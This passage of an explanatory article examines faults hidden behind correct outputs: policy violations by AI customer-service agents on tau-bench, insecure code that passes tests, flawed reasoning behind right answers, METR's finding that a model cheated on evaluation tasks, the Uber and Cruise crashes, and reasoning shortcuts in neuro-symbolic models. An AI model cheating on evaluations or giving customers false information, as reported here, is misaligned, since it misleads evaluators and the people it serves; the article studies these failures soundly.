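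- **Execution consistency:** it has carried out the actions it claims to have carried out.
- **Intent adherence:** it respects the customer's stated wishes.
- **Question fulfilment:** it answers every direct question or explains why it does not.

Each check gives 1 or 0. The researchers multiply the benchmark's own verdict U, also 1 or 0, by all six results:

$$U' = U \cdot I_1 \cdot I_2 \cdot I_3 \cdot I_4 \cdot I_5 \cdot I_6$$

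A single violation therefore turns a success into a failure. Cao and colleagues call a success with at least one violation a *corrupt success*.

| Model and domain | Success rate | Success rate without violations | Share of successes with a violation | All four trials succeed | All four succeed without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
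| Kimi, shop | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Kimi, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Mistral, shop | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Mistral, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The checks change the ranking. In the shop, Mistral solves more tasks than Kimi, but Kimi solves more without a violation. The share of tasks solved in all four trials falls the most in relative terms, because a violation in any one trial disqualifies the task. GPT-5 had the best result in the shop, solving 24% of tasks in all four trials without breaking a rule or misinforming the customer.

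In one airline conversation, Kimi told a customer that a flight would leave at 5 p.m., although its tool had returned 23:00. Kimi then booked the right flight, so the database was correct and the benchmark recorded a success. In another conversation, a customer with ordinary membership claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile and received the correct status, but still described her as a Gold member in its note to a staff member. The benchmark required only that the agent look up the profile and leave the database unchanged.

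Whether these are masked faults depends on what counts as the system's output. If the output is only the final database, the wrong departure time is an intermediate result that did no harm. But the customer also receives the message, and if that counts as output, the agent has failed and the benchmark did not detect it.

The violations also vary in seriousness, but the six checks treat an invented price and an unanswered question as equally serious, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The 27% to 78% is therefore the share of successes with *any* violation, and the share with violations that would matter to an airline could be much smaller.

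#### GPT-5 as judge and contestant

GPT-5 judged all the conversations, including its own. Cao and colleagues checked 150 randomly sampled judgements by hand and confirmed 134. They also reviewed all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain and confirmed 94% of those in GPT-5's conversations, 94% in Kimi's and 95% in Mistral's.

These reviews show that most of the violations GPT-5 reported were real, but not how many it overlooked. A model that misunderstands a rule when it serves a customer may misunderstand the same rule when it judges the conversation. GPT-5 flagged 32 of its own roughly 120 airline successes, or 27%. If it overlooked violations in 16 others and in none of Kimi's, its true rate would be 40%, slightly above Kimi's 38%. A second judge from another developer, or a manual review of conversations that GPT-5 had passed, would help determine how many violations it missed.

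#### Defects in the benchmark

The manual review also found errors in τ-bench itself. In one task, a customer demanded to cancel a ticket, which the rules did not allow. GPT-5 correctly refused this and two further requests that broke the rules, then offered to book a new flight for $186. The customer agreed, but the program simulating her ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 could not make the booking.

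The benchmark counted this as a success because the database had not changed. If the agent had made the booking, which the airline's rules allow, the benchmark would have counted a failure. The task's written criteria require only that the old reservation stay as it is, so a new booking satisfies them, but the automatic database comparison penalises any change. In a similar case, the conversation ended before the agent could complete a confirmed booking for $771.

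The judge also recorded a violation of execution consistency because no booking followed the customer's confirmation, although the simulator had caused the omission. The same happened in four of the 14 conversations in which Mistral failed this check. Cao and colleagues describe such cases as few, but the cases show that an oracle can pass a run for the wrong reason when it would have rejected a better one.

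### Security holes in code that passes its tests

A coding agent can repair the behaviour that a test checks but leave the program open to attack. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 security-related programming tasks to seven agent systems. Four divide the work among several agents with roles such as planner, engineer and reviewer, and three use a single agent. All seven ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model much less capable than the leading ones of 2026. The researchers excluded 20 runs without valid output, which left 1,030 *traces*, or records of agents at work.

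They called a failure "silent" if the code passed two ordinary checks but not a later security check. The ordinary checks were that the code parses without errors and passes the available functional tests. The researchers then ran a scanner that looks for known insecure patterns and calculated a risk score:

$$R = \sum_s w_s + \sum_j b_j\,c\,t_j + 10\,\delta - \min(2n, 10)$$

The first sum adds points for each source of outside input, such as 4 for data from a web request. The second adds points for each dangerous operation, such as 10 for running a system command. The factor c is 1.5 if the code also takes outside input, and t is 1.3 if the operation matches the weakness that the task is about (otherwise each is 1). If the original insecure pattern remains, δ is 1 and adds 10 points. Finally, n is the number of kinds of safeguard present (up to five), and each subtracts 2 points.

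Suppose a task asks an agent to stop outside input from reaching a system command, but the agent merely checks the input's length. The score is

$$4 + 10 \times 1.5 \times 1.3 + 10 - 2 = 31.5$$

which is well above the threshold of 15. With all five kinds of safeguard, the score would still be 23.5, whether or not they made the command safe. A person therefore had to look at every flagged patch.

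The scanner and the score together flagged 252 patches. Manual review confirmed 170 of them, including 39 in which the agent had built a real but incomplete defence, and rejected the rest. Two reviewers independently classified a sample of 35, and their agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In 82 of the confirmed cases, the agent left out a necessary protection. Often it kept a dangerous command from the original code and made only cosmetic changes around it, such as renaming variables. In 52 cases it introduced a new weakness, such as a password written into the code, and in 36 its protection was too weak.

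The 170 cases are 16.5% of all traces, but this is not an estimate of how often coding agents fail silently. Bai and colleagues chose the later tasks to find more examples of patterns they had already seen or had too few of. Nobody reviewed the patches that passed the security checks, so the number of missed cases is unknown. The failures were also not independent. On 26 tasks, at least three of the seven systems left the same kind of weakness, and these account for 107 of the 170 cases. The cause may be the shared model or the tasks themselves.

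Adding a reviewing agent helped little. Most confirmed cases from multi-agent systems had passed through one, and it rarely objected to the weakness. In one case, the planner left out the requirement that users must not be able to request files outside a certain folder. The engineer followed the plan, and the reviewer checked whether the program matched it. Such a reviewer is another output-only test, because it has no more information about the missing requirement than the agents before it.

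Whether an insecure patch counts as a hidden fault also depends on the system's boundary. The agents' final output is the patch, so an insecure patch is a wrong output that the tests did not detect. For the program that contains the patch, however, the weakness is a fault that ordinary inputs do not reveal. In the example with the system command, the tests used only harmless inputs and got the expected results. An attacker would write the revealing input on purpose, so its frequency in normal use is a poor measure of the danger.

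### Wrong steps behind correct answers

Cao and colleagues note that their checks cover what an agent does and says, so they would miss bad reasoning that produces good behaviour. Researchers who study mathematics and science questions can look for such reasoning directly, because models usually write out their steps. However, it is hard to decide which errors should count.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses a language model to audit solutions to mathematical problems, with strict instructions to mark the reasoning as flawed if any step is invalid or unsupported, even when the answer is correct. Guessing, skipped steps, logical errors and arithmetic errors all count as flaws.

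*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) shows how much depends on such a rule. The researchers examined 24 traces that contained a reasoning error but ended in the right answer, and asked what part the error played:

| Role of the error | Traces |
|---|---|
| In a line of thought that the model abandoned, or corrected before the conclusion | 8 |
| In an additional claim that the answer did not need | 7 |
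| In a calculation, but too small to change the requested conclusion | 7 |
| In the argument that supports the answer | 2 |

Under the strict rule, all 24 solutions would probably count as flawed. If a solution is flawed only when its supporting argument fails, only 2 would. A published rate of "flawed reasoning behind correct answers" could therefore differ by a factor of 12 for the same solutions, depending on the rule.

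In one of the two remaining cases, a language model had to work out how putting a mute on a violin's bridge affects three parameters of a model of the instrument, including whether the third goes up or down. It gave no valid argument for the third, but its answer was right because the mute's added mass also lowers that parameter. In the other case, a language model had to count a system's modes below a threshold. Its argument was faulty, but the modes it counted did lie below the threshold, so the total was correct.

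The seven calculation errors are the closest match to masking, since a wrong number entered the solution without changing the conclusion. Many readers would not call the abandoned lines of thought faults, because a person who tries an approach, notices a mistake and starts again has reasoned well. Human graders disagreed most about errors in such exploratory reasoning during a pilot test of the scheme.

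Other evidence suggests that unsupported answers are common on hard problems, at least for the models of 2025. For *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), people annotated each step of language models' solutions to a collection of olympiad problems. Logical fallacies and guessing made up most of the errors in the solutions with flawed reasoning. *SKYLENAGE Technical Report* (2025) describes frequent shortcuts and answers that were correct by chance, despite high accuracy, on two sets of difficult mathematical problems. It gives no measured rate for these faults, and lists scores for individual steps as future work.

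Comparing rates between easy and hard problems raises a further difficulty. Solutions in the olympiad collection have between 1 and 13 steps, with a median of 5. Suppose 2% of all steps contain an error that does not affect the answer, independently of each other. The chance of at least one such error is

$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 10\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - 0.98^{13} \approx 23\%$$

for 5 and 13 steps respectively. The strict rule would find more than twice as many flawed solutions among the longest ones, even though the model is no less careful at any single step. To learn whether difficulty itself makes models reason worse, one would have to compare errors per step as well as per solution. The annotations also have a use beyond measurement, since they can serve as training labels for single steps.

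*The Answer Is Not the Argument* reports that giving the correct answer to a monitor, a model that checks another model's work, does not help it find these errors. The final answer was already correct in all 24 traces.

### When cheating counts as success

Sometimes a system reaches the required result in a way that the test's designers meant to exclude. METR (2026), a non-profit research group that measures AI systems' abilities, encountered this when evaluating OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this figure does not measure how long the model can keep running.

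The model made a number of attempts that METR classified as cheating. Its score depends on what one does with them:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

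None of the treatments is obviously right. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have solved the tasks honestly, but nobody knows whether it could have, since it didn't try or didn't finish. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR without data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, and the confidence interval grew until it was almost useless.

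This example differs from the earlier ones because METR noticed the cheating. An evaluator who checked only the results would have arrived at the figure of over 270 hours without knowing there was a choice to make.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

These results can't be combined into one estimate of how often a correct output hides a fault, because the studies use different units. Jahangirova and colleagues count runs of a faulty program, Abou Assi and colleagues count tests, and Cao and colleagues count successful conversations. The first two start with programs known to contain a bug, so their rates don't show how many programs have one. Cao and colleagues measure how many successful conversations contain a violation, which is closer to what the owner of a system wants to know. Other researchers insert faults into agents, and their rates depend on the faults they choose.

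The faults also differ in kind. Suppose an airline's agent handles a refund. It opens the record of the wrong passenger, who happens to have paid the same fare. It adds 30 and 45 dollars, writes 85, and corrects this to 75 in the next line. Then it pays the refund without asking for the confirmation the rules require. The customer receives the right amount, so a test that checks only the output passes.

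The wrong record is a corrupted state because a correctly working agent would have held different data at that point. It will cause a wrong refund as soon as the two fares differ. The sum of 85 is a wrong step, but the agent has already corrected it, so it poses no further risk in this conversation. The missing confirmation is a broken rule, and would be even if every number were right and every customer would have agreed, because the airline wants customers to have the choice.

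A comparison with a correct run would find the wrong record, a strict grader of reasoning would flag the sum, and a policy compliance check would find the missing confirmation. Correcting how the agent looks up passengers would not change how often the other two problems occur.

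## What do self-driving systems show about hidden faults?

Self-driving cars leave unusually good records of component faults. Their software divides driving into clear tasks, such as classifying objects and predicting their paths. The cars record many of the intermediate results, and serious crashes lead to public investigations. The investigations of a 2018 crash involving an Uber test car and a 2023 crash involving a driverless Cruise car are detailed enough to show which results were wrong and which of those errors affected what the car did.

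### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the car's decisions from its data.

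The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how the software handled objects around the car. The software first classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", then predicted its path from its previous positions and a likely goal, which depended on the class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally have the goal of continuing along that lane. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were.

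Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its previous positions. A person walking steadily across the road could therefore become a new object with no known movement several times in a few seconds. This is what happened in Tempe:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | no conflict predicted |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | no conflict predicted |
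| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | no conflict predicted |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | no conflict predicted |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane | no conflict predicted |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | no conflict predicted |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | no conflict predicted |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around her |
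| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path | recognises an emergency but suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's path | sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |

The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and reported no sensor failure, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. These misclassifications mattered so much because of a second fault, in path prediction. The software did not keep her earlier positions, which would have shown her moving towards the car's lane.

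A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, ignoring any delay in the brakes, suggests that the car could have stopped before reaching her if it had started braking 2.5 seconds before the impact. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 m/s³. Within these limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was then about 48 metres away from her, but when it recognised the emergency 1.3 seconds later, only about 22 metres remained.

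The software then suppressed braking for one second, which gave it time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned about false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision, which was no longer possible.

The software faults explain only part of the crash. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB names her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and lists Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

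#### Why 50,000 earlier trips did not reveal the fault

Uber's test cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks.

A wrong prediction leads to a collision only if the car and the pedestrian are on course to reach the same place at the same time, and neither the pedestrian nor the operator prevents it. If someone crosses well ahead of the car or waits for it to pass, the car can behave correctly despite predicting the wrong path. The operators' display showed the route and the car's movement, so they would have noticed a misclassification mainly through odd driving. Uber expected them to intervene when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified something.

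There was no warning in the crash statistics. Uber had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. The test car hit something in only two, once a bent bollard and once a parked car.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its class changed, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a later version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This version combined several changes, so the simulation does not show whether keeping the previous positions would have been enough by itself.

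### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car struck her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and included a redacted copy of its report in a filing with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

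Exponent concludes that the car might not have been able to avoid the first impact. It would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds earlier, when the woman had only just landed in its lane. The car also moved after the impact, whereas an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

After a collision, a component of Cruise's software estimates which side of the car was hit and chooses a response. It relies on the positions of nearby objects just before the impact. The woman was lying on the ground, and the laser sensors that supplied these positions detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The component therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact instead of a frontal one.

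The car was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay in place after a frontal impact, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact like the one it had supposedly detected. It was already in that lane, but the software's map had the lane's outer edge labelled wrongly, so the software did not classify the car's position as a place to stop. The car moved off and reached 7.7 mph.

Exponent calls the misjudged impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Its description implies that neither fault would have made the car drive on without the other:

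| Judgement of the impact | Lane edge in the map | Car's action after stopping |
|---|---|---|
| frontal (correct) | correct | stays |
| frontal (correct) | wrong | stays |
| side (wrong) | correct | stays, since it is already in the outermost lane |
| side (wrong) | wrong | drives on |

Only the case in the last row actually happened. In the third row, a test that checked whether the car stayed still would pass even though the car had misjudged the collision. Engineers who repeated this scenario with one fault at a time would not detect either fault from the car's movement.

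A third error was that, after the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise car recognised her as a pedestrian only intermittently. This could not change the car's response, because when the software chooses how to respond to a collision, it treats everything as a pedestrian except motor vehicles and other large objects. Here again, a later step hid an error by discarding detail.

The car eventually stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. The software did not classify or track the woman while she was under the car, although her feet and lower legs were in a side camera's view the whole time. Someone who knew only that the car had stopped by itself might have assumed that it had detected her.

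#### A fault that needs a collision first

This part of the software chooses a response only after a collision, so earlier driving had hardly tested it. In more than five million miles of driving, this was the first crash in which a Cruise car was involved in injuring a pedestrian. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path. All 950 copies of the software covered by the recall had the fault.

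Cruise spent about three weeks searching its past driving data and running simulations. It estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, five million miles of driving would produce an average of 0.05 to 0.5 such collisions, so there would probably be none even though every car had the fault. The recall report does not explain how Cruise made this estimate.

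Cruise responded by updating the collision component. With the update, the car would have stayed still on 2 October. The recall report does not mention the lane edge. A similar error elsewhere in the map could remain harmless until the car had some other reason to pull over there.

Cruise had recalled software earlier that year because of a different component fault. The recall notice *Ads software error may cause crash* covers 300 vehicles whose software could wrongly predict the movement of articulated vehicles, such as buses and tractor-trailers. A score averaged over all traffic could easily hide such a fault.

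### Why recorded driving can hide a blind planner

Crashes are too rare and too varied to show how often a planner (the component that chooses the car's path) gets by without good information about its surroundings. Researchers can test this more directly with recorded drives. In an *open-loop* test, the system receives the recorded sensor data and proposes a path, but the recording continues as before whatever it proposes. The usual score is the average distance between the proposed positions and those of the human driver:

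$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t\rVert$$

where $\hat{p}_t$ is the proposed position at time t, $p_t$ is the driver's position and T is the number of times compared.

*Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) is one of the studies in which planners given little or no information about the scene scored well on recorded driving. "Ego status" means data about the car's own motion, such as speed and acceleration.

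An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a test contains 100 short recordings. In 95 of them, the driver continues straight ahead at a steady speed, and in the other five, the driver brakes for a pedestrian at 3 m/s². A blind planner always continues at the current speed. Its average error is 0.2 metres in the steady recordings. In the five others, it is 1.5 metres too far ahead after one second, 6 metres after two and 13.5 metres after three, an average of 7 metres. Its overall error is

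$$0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 7 = 0.54 \text{ metres}$$

A second planner detects every pedestrian and brakes, but its paths always differ from the driver's by 0.6 metres. The blind planner gets the better score, although it would have hit all five pedestrians.

The test can also give the planner the correct response. If the human driver has already begun to brake when a recording starts, a planner that knows the car's acceleration can continue braking without detecting the pedestrian. The test then doesn't measure whether the system can detect the pedestrian, because the driver has already done so.

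### When the car's actions change the scene

In a *closed-loop* test, the system's decisions affect what happens next. If the car drifts to one side, the next camera image shows the road from a different position. Suppose a planner steers 10 centimetres too far to the right every second. An open-loop test that restarts each second from the human driver's position will always find an error of 10 centimetres. In a closed-loop test, the car could be a metre off course after ten seconds.

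In *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe how such errors compound in systems trained to imitate human drivers. An error leads the system into a situation that the drivers' recordings do not contain, where it makes further mistakes. They also warn that scores on recorded data often do not match performance on the road, and note a shift towards closed-loop benchmarks such as CARLA and nuPlan.

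The Uber investigation included a closed-loop test. Uber's converted Volvo had its original emergency braking system, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. To find out what the system would have done, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17, because braking delayed its arrival and gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it slowed to less than 10 mph before hitting her. A replay of the original sensor data could not have produced this result, because the car in the recording would have kept approaching at its original speed.

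But Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so it could not have revealed a fault in how the car detects pedestrians at night. The NTSB also cites a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation. A standard car of the same model, travelling at the Uber car's speed, approached a moving dummy with a bicycle and either avoided it or slowed down considerably. This test is better evidence about the complete braking system because it included the real sensors.

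However realistic it is, a closed-loop test that records only collisions and traffic violations is still an output-only test.

### Scoring a detection error by its effect on the plan

An ordinary detection score compares the reported objects with the real ones. It may count an overlooked parked car far behind the vehicle as a serious error, even though the car would have driven the same way if it had seen it. Some researchers instead run the planner twice, once with the detected objects $\hat{O}$ and once with the true objects O, and measure how much the plan π changes:

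$$\Delta = d\big(\pi(\hat{O}),\, \pi(O)\big)$$

Here d is a measure of how much two plans differ, such as the average distance between their positions. The overlooked parked car scores zero. A cyclist whom the detector places one metre too far to the right could score highly if this wrongly puts him outside the car's lane.

This is useful for deciding which errors to fix first, but the result depends on the planner. Suppose an engineer working on Uber's software had corrected the woman's class from "other" to "pedestrian" at a single moment 5.2 seconds before the impact, and rerun the rest of the software. The software did not assign a goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and might predict such a path only after continuously tracking someone as a pedestrian. The correction would probably have left the plan unchanged, so the engineer would have judged the wrong class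 harmless. The fault in the later component would have hidden the classification fault from the test as well as from the operator.

A plan-based score also leaves out errors that the current planner masks. A conventional detection score counts them, so it makes sense to use both.

### Is it safer to divide the system or train it as one?

The two crashes are also relevant to a long-running dispute about how to build self-driving systems. Supporters of end-to-end training argue that the boundaries between components cause errors. Xu and colleagues write that errors accumulate as modules pass results to one another, and that the whole system is hard to optimise when engineers develop its parts separately. End-to-end training allows all parts of the network to adjust to the final driving task.

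Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, adds that information is lost at the boundaries between modules. A detector typically passes on a box around each object and a label, but not the rest of the scene. For example, it may produce the same box and label for a pedestrian watching the car and one looking at a phone, although a human driver would treat them differently.

The main argument for a modular pipeline is that engineers can inspect its intermediate results. Kapse notes that they can trace an error to one module and often replace that module without changing much of the rest. In a network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking, it is much harder to find out why the car made a bad decision. Such a network also needs large and varied training data and may handle rare situations poorly.

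The Uber crash supports both critics and defenders of modular pipelines. Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it stopped using her previous positions, which is the kind of information loss that critics describe. But investigators could identify this fault only because the software had recorded a classification and a predicted path for her at each stage. Being able to inspect these results did not prevent the crash, because someone also has to compare them with what is really on the road.

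In the Cruise crash, a camera captured the woman's legs, but the car pulled over without using this information. A network trained end to end could in principle have used the camera image directly. But to learn to stay still, it would have needed suitable examples, and Cruise's cars had not injured a pedestrian in the previous five million miles. Engineers could have written the rule "do not move if someone may be under the car" without examples, but the car would still have needed a component to detect when the rule applied.

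The two designs are also less distinct than they appear in the dispute. Cruise's system had separate components for perception, prediction and planning, but Exponent describes the prediction model as "end-to-end". Here the phrase refers to how that one component was trained.

Neither crash shows which design has fewer hidden faults, because neither company ran the alternative under the same conditions. Kapse proposes a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions for choosing a design and applies it to ten published systems. Its recommendation at least partly matched the actual design in seven of the ten. This result shows how well the checklist reproduces engineers' choices, but not whether those choices made the systems safer.

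#### Hybrids, and what the planner actually uses

Many researchers now combine the two approaches. Xu and colleagues describe systems such as UniAD, MP3 and DiffStack, which keep intermediate representations for perception and prediction but train them together with the planner for a shared objective. Such a hybrid can output a list of objects and lanes for engineers to inspect, while the planner still influences how the earlier parts learn.

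Whether the list helps to find a hidden fault depends on how the planner is connected to it. If the planner learns about other road users only from the list, it has no information about a pedestrian who is missing from it. The list then shows what information about them was available to the planner. The planner may still ignore some entries, for instance because the car's own speed was usually enough to predict the human driver's path in training.

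Now suppose the planner receives the network's internal activity, and a separate branch of the network produces the list from the same activity. The branch may report a pedestrian correctly while the planner fails to use the information, or it may miss a pedestrian for whom the planner brakes correctly. An engineer who checks the list is therefore not checking the result that controls the car.

Engineers can test whether a car's planner relies on an intermediate result, such as the list of detected objects, by changing that result and checking whether the plan changes. If they delete a pedestrian from the list and the car still brakes, the planner may be getting the information by another route or braking for another reason, such as a red light. To find out which, they would need to repeat the test in a scene where the pedestrian is the only reason to stop. If the planner does not receive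 the list, deleting her from it can never change the plan, so the engineers would have to alter the system's internal activity instead.

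## Why can training on final outputs leave the parts wrong?

Neural networks learn by adjusting their internal values to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far their outputs are from the right ones. In end-to-end training, the loss depends only on the final outputs. Two versions of a network that give the same final output on every training example therefore have the same loss, even if their intermediate results differ. The loss is the same even if one version detects pedestrians correctly and the other mistakes them for something else, as long as their final outputs match.

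In conventional software, a later step may hide a fault that a programmer introduced. In a trained network, the later step can also cause the fault. If that step gives the same output for a right and a wrong intermediate result, training on final outputs may produce either one. Researchers have analysed this most thoroughly for *neuro-symbolic predictors*, because people decide in advance what each intermediate result in these systems should mean.

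### Two sums that fit the wrong digits

In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a neural network extracts *concepts* from an input, such as the digits in a picture, and fixed rules turn these concepts into a *label*, such as the sum of the digits. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), developers usually train such systems on labels alone, because annotating the concepts in every picture can be expensive.

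Their simplest example is a system that adds handwritten digits. Suppose its training data consists of only two examples: pictures of a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and pictures of a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. The network reads each picture separately, and the rule adds the two results. Besides the intended reading, the following one also fits:

| Digit in the picture | Intended reading | Alternative reading |
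|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

With the alternative reading, the first sum becomes 3 + 6 = 9 and the second becomes 1 + 4 = 5. Both labels are right, although the network has misread all four digits.

This is only one of many possibilities. The network can read the 4 as any digit from 0 to 9, as long as its readings of the 4 and the 5 add up to 9, which gives 10 options. Its readings of the 3 and the 2 must add up to 5, which gives 6 options. Of the 60 combinations, 59 contain at least one misread digit.

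A new sum can reveal the fault. Given a 4 and a 3, the network with the alternative reading would take them for 3 and 1 and answer 4 instead of 7. More training examples can prevent the fault. For instance, the network gets 5 + 5 = 10 right only if it reads the 5 correctly, and the first example then requires it to read the 4 correctly too.

Researchers call the alternative reading a *reasoning shortcut*. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training labels as well as any other but does not match the true concepts. This definition excludes ordinary mistakes, which lower the score on the training labels and might disappear with longer training.

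### Pedestrians, red lights and an ambulance

In other tasks, no amount of extra data helps. Suppose a driving system recognises pedestrians and red lights, and must stop the car if either is present. A network that always swaps the two will still choose the right action every time.

The loss shows why training cannot correct the swap. In DeepProbLog, a widely used neuro-symbolic system, the network gives a probability to each combination of concepts c. The probability of a label y for an image x is the sum over all combinations that the rule turns into that label:

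$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{c\,:\,\text{rule}(c)\,=\,y} P(c \mid x)$$

An image shows a pedestrian and no red light, and is labelled "stop". One network gives a probability of 0.97 to "pedestrian only" and 0.03 to "neither". Another gives 0.97 to "red light only" and 0.03 to "neither". For both, the probability of "stop" is 0.97 and the loss, the negative logarithm of that number, is about 0.03. Further training will raise the probability of "stop" in both networks, but the second can raise it by giving "red light only" an even higher probability.

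The overview by Marconato and colleagues continues the example with an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. If engineers take the network from the car and combine it with the new rule, the swap matters:

| In the image | Swapped network reports | Car's action | Correct action for the ambulance in an emergency | Ambulance's action with the swapped network |
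|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | goes (correct) | go | goes |
| red light | pedestrian | stops (correct) | go | stops |
| pedestrian | red light | stops (correct) | stop | goes |
| both | both | stops (correct) | stop | stops |

The ambulance waits at an empty crossing and drives on when a pedestrian is in front of it. The four rows cover every combination of the two concepts, so even a complete set of training images would contain no case that reveals the car's fault. Such cases appear only when the rule changes.

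### Which relabellings can training not detect?

Both examples meet the same condition. Let c be the true concepts in an input, let a be a *relabelling* that turns the true concepts into those the network reports, and let "rule" be the fixed step from concepts to label. Training on labels cannot detect the relabelling if

$$\text{rule}(a(c)) = \text{rule}(c) \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in the training data}$$

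In other words, c and a(c) must be a collision, like those that hide faults in conventional software. A rule with no collisions has no shortcuts. If two concepts can each be 0 or 1, the rule "twice the first plus the second" gives a different label for each of the four combinations, so a network that gets every label right must also get the concepts right. The rule "1 if either concept is 1" gives the same label for three of the four.

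*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2026) describes shortcuts as symmetries of the rules. Just as a square looks the same after a quarter turn, the stop rule gives the same result if "pedestrian" and "red light" are swapped. This description fits relabellings that can be reversed. But a network may also report a red light whenever the car must stop, and that relabelling can't be reversed because the report doesn't show whether there was a pedestrian.

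#### Counting them

Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, give a formula for the case in which the training data contains every combination of concepts and the network can in principle learn any relabelling. If S(y) is the set of combinations with the label y, and |S(y)| is their number, the number of relabellings that fit every label is

$$\prod_y |S(y)|^{|S(y)|}$$

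In the driving example, three combinations mean "stop", and the network may read each of them as any of the three. Only one combination means "go", so the network must read it correctly. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 relabellings that fit every label. One is the intended reading and the other 26 are shortcuts. Only five of the shortcuts can be reversed, because there are six ways to rearrange three combinations and one of them is the intended reading.

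The number grows quickly as concepts are added. Suppose the system also has the concept "green light", and the car may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. Seven of the eight combinations now mean "stop", so the formula gives 7⁷ = 823,543. Missing data also increases the number. If the two-concept training set never shows a pedestrian and a red light together, the network may read that combination in any of four ways instead of three, and the number rises from 27 to 36.

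A restriction on what the network can learn has the opposite effect. Consider a system that reads three bits (zeros or ones) and reports whether the number of ones is odd. Four combinations have each label, so the formula gives

$$4^4 \times 4^4 = 65{,}536$$

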